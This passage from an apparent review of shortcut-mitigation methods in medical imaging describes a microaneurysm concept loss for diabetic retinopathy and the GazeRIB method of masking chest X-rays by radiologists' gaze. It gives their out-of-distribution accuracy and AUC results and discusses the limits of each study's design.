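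In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) encourage a network to use a valid concept rather than discourage it from using a shortcut. The network detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the concept is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. They made examples of the concept by pasting patches with microaneurysms onto images of healthy eyes, and counterexamples by pasting healthy patches in the same way. They computed a concept direction from 128 such pairs. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between an image's features and their component along that direction. If the features are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the component is (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Features that point the opposite way to the concept direction also have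 a loss of 0, so the network can still distinguish healthy eyes from diseased ones.

Corbetta and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on five others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, for which guessing gives 50%. The ordinary network scored 96.8% on its own collection and averaged 57.2% on the others. With the concept loss, these figures were 94.7% and 58.3%. Another method, which predicts from concepts after training, averaged 59.8% on the outside collections, and combining it with the concept loss gave 61.2%. The gains are statistically significant but recover very little of the roughly 40 points the ordinary network lost on the outside collections.

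The loss helped more against markers that Corbetta and colleagues had added to the training images, but only when its weight came from an experiment on artificial pictures. When they tuned the weight on validation images containing the same markers, the search favoured networks that used the markers, as in Viviano and colleagues' experiments. The loss had almost no effect in ResNet152, a much larger network.

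*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used radiologists' eye movements to choose the relevant regions. Eight radiologists and trainees had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times, and a program blacked out whatever they hadn't looked at. Kittisut and colleagues trained the networks on these images, then froze them and trained a new final classifier on complete X-rays. Much like training on shuffled copies, this method changes the input and doesn't penalise saliency maps.

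The networks were tested on two outside datasets without further training. On the first, the average AUC was 0.688 without eye tracking, 0.688 with one reader's gaze and 0.730 with the gaze of all eight readers. On the second, the averages were 0.674, 0.660 and 0.682, and the gain from using eight readers was not significant (p = .054). Using one reader's gaze kept only about a fifth of each image, so it probably removed useful evidence too.

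The comparison without eye tracking trained only the final classifier, while the others trained the whole network, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the networks that used single readers had it too and still failed, though they trained on fewer images. Training the full network on the same 80 X-rays without blacking anything out would isolate the effect of the gaze.

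The results at the home hospital did not predict those elsewhere. Of the eight readers, the one whose gaze improved performance most at the home hospital ranked last on both outside collections, where using that reader's gaze lowered AUC by 0.016 and 0.024.
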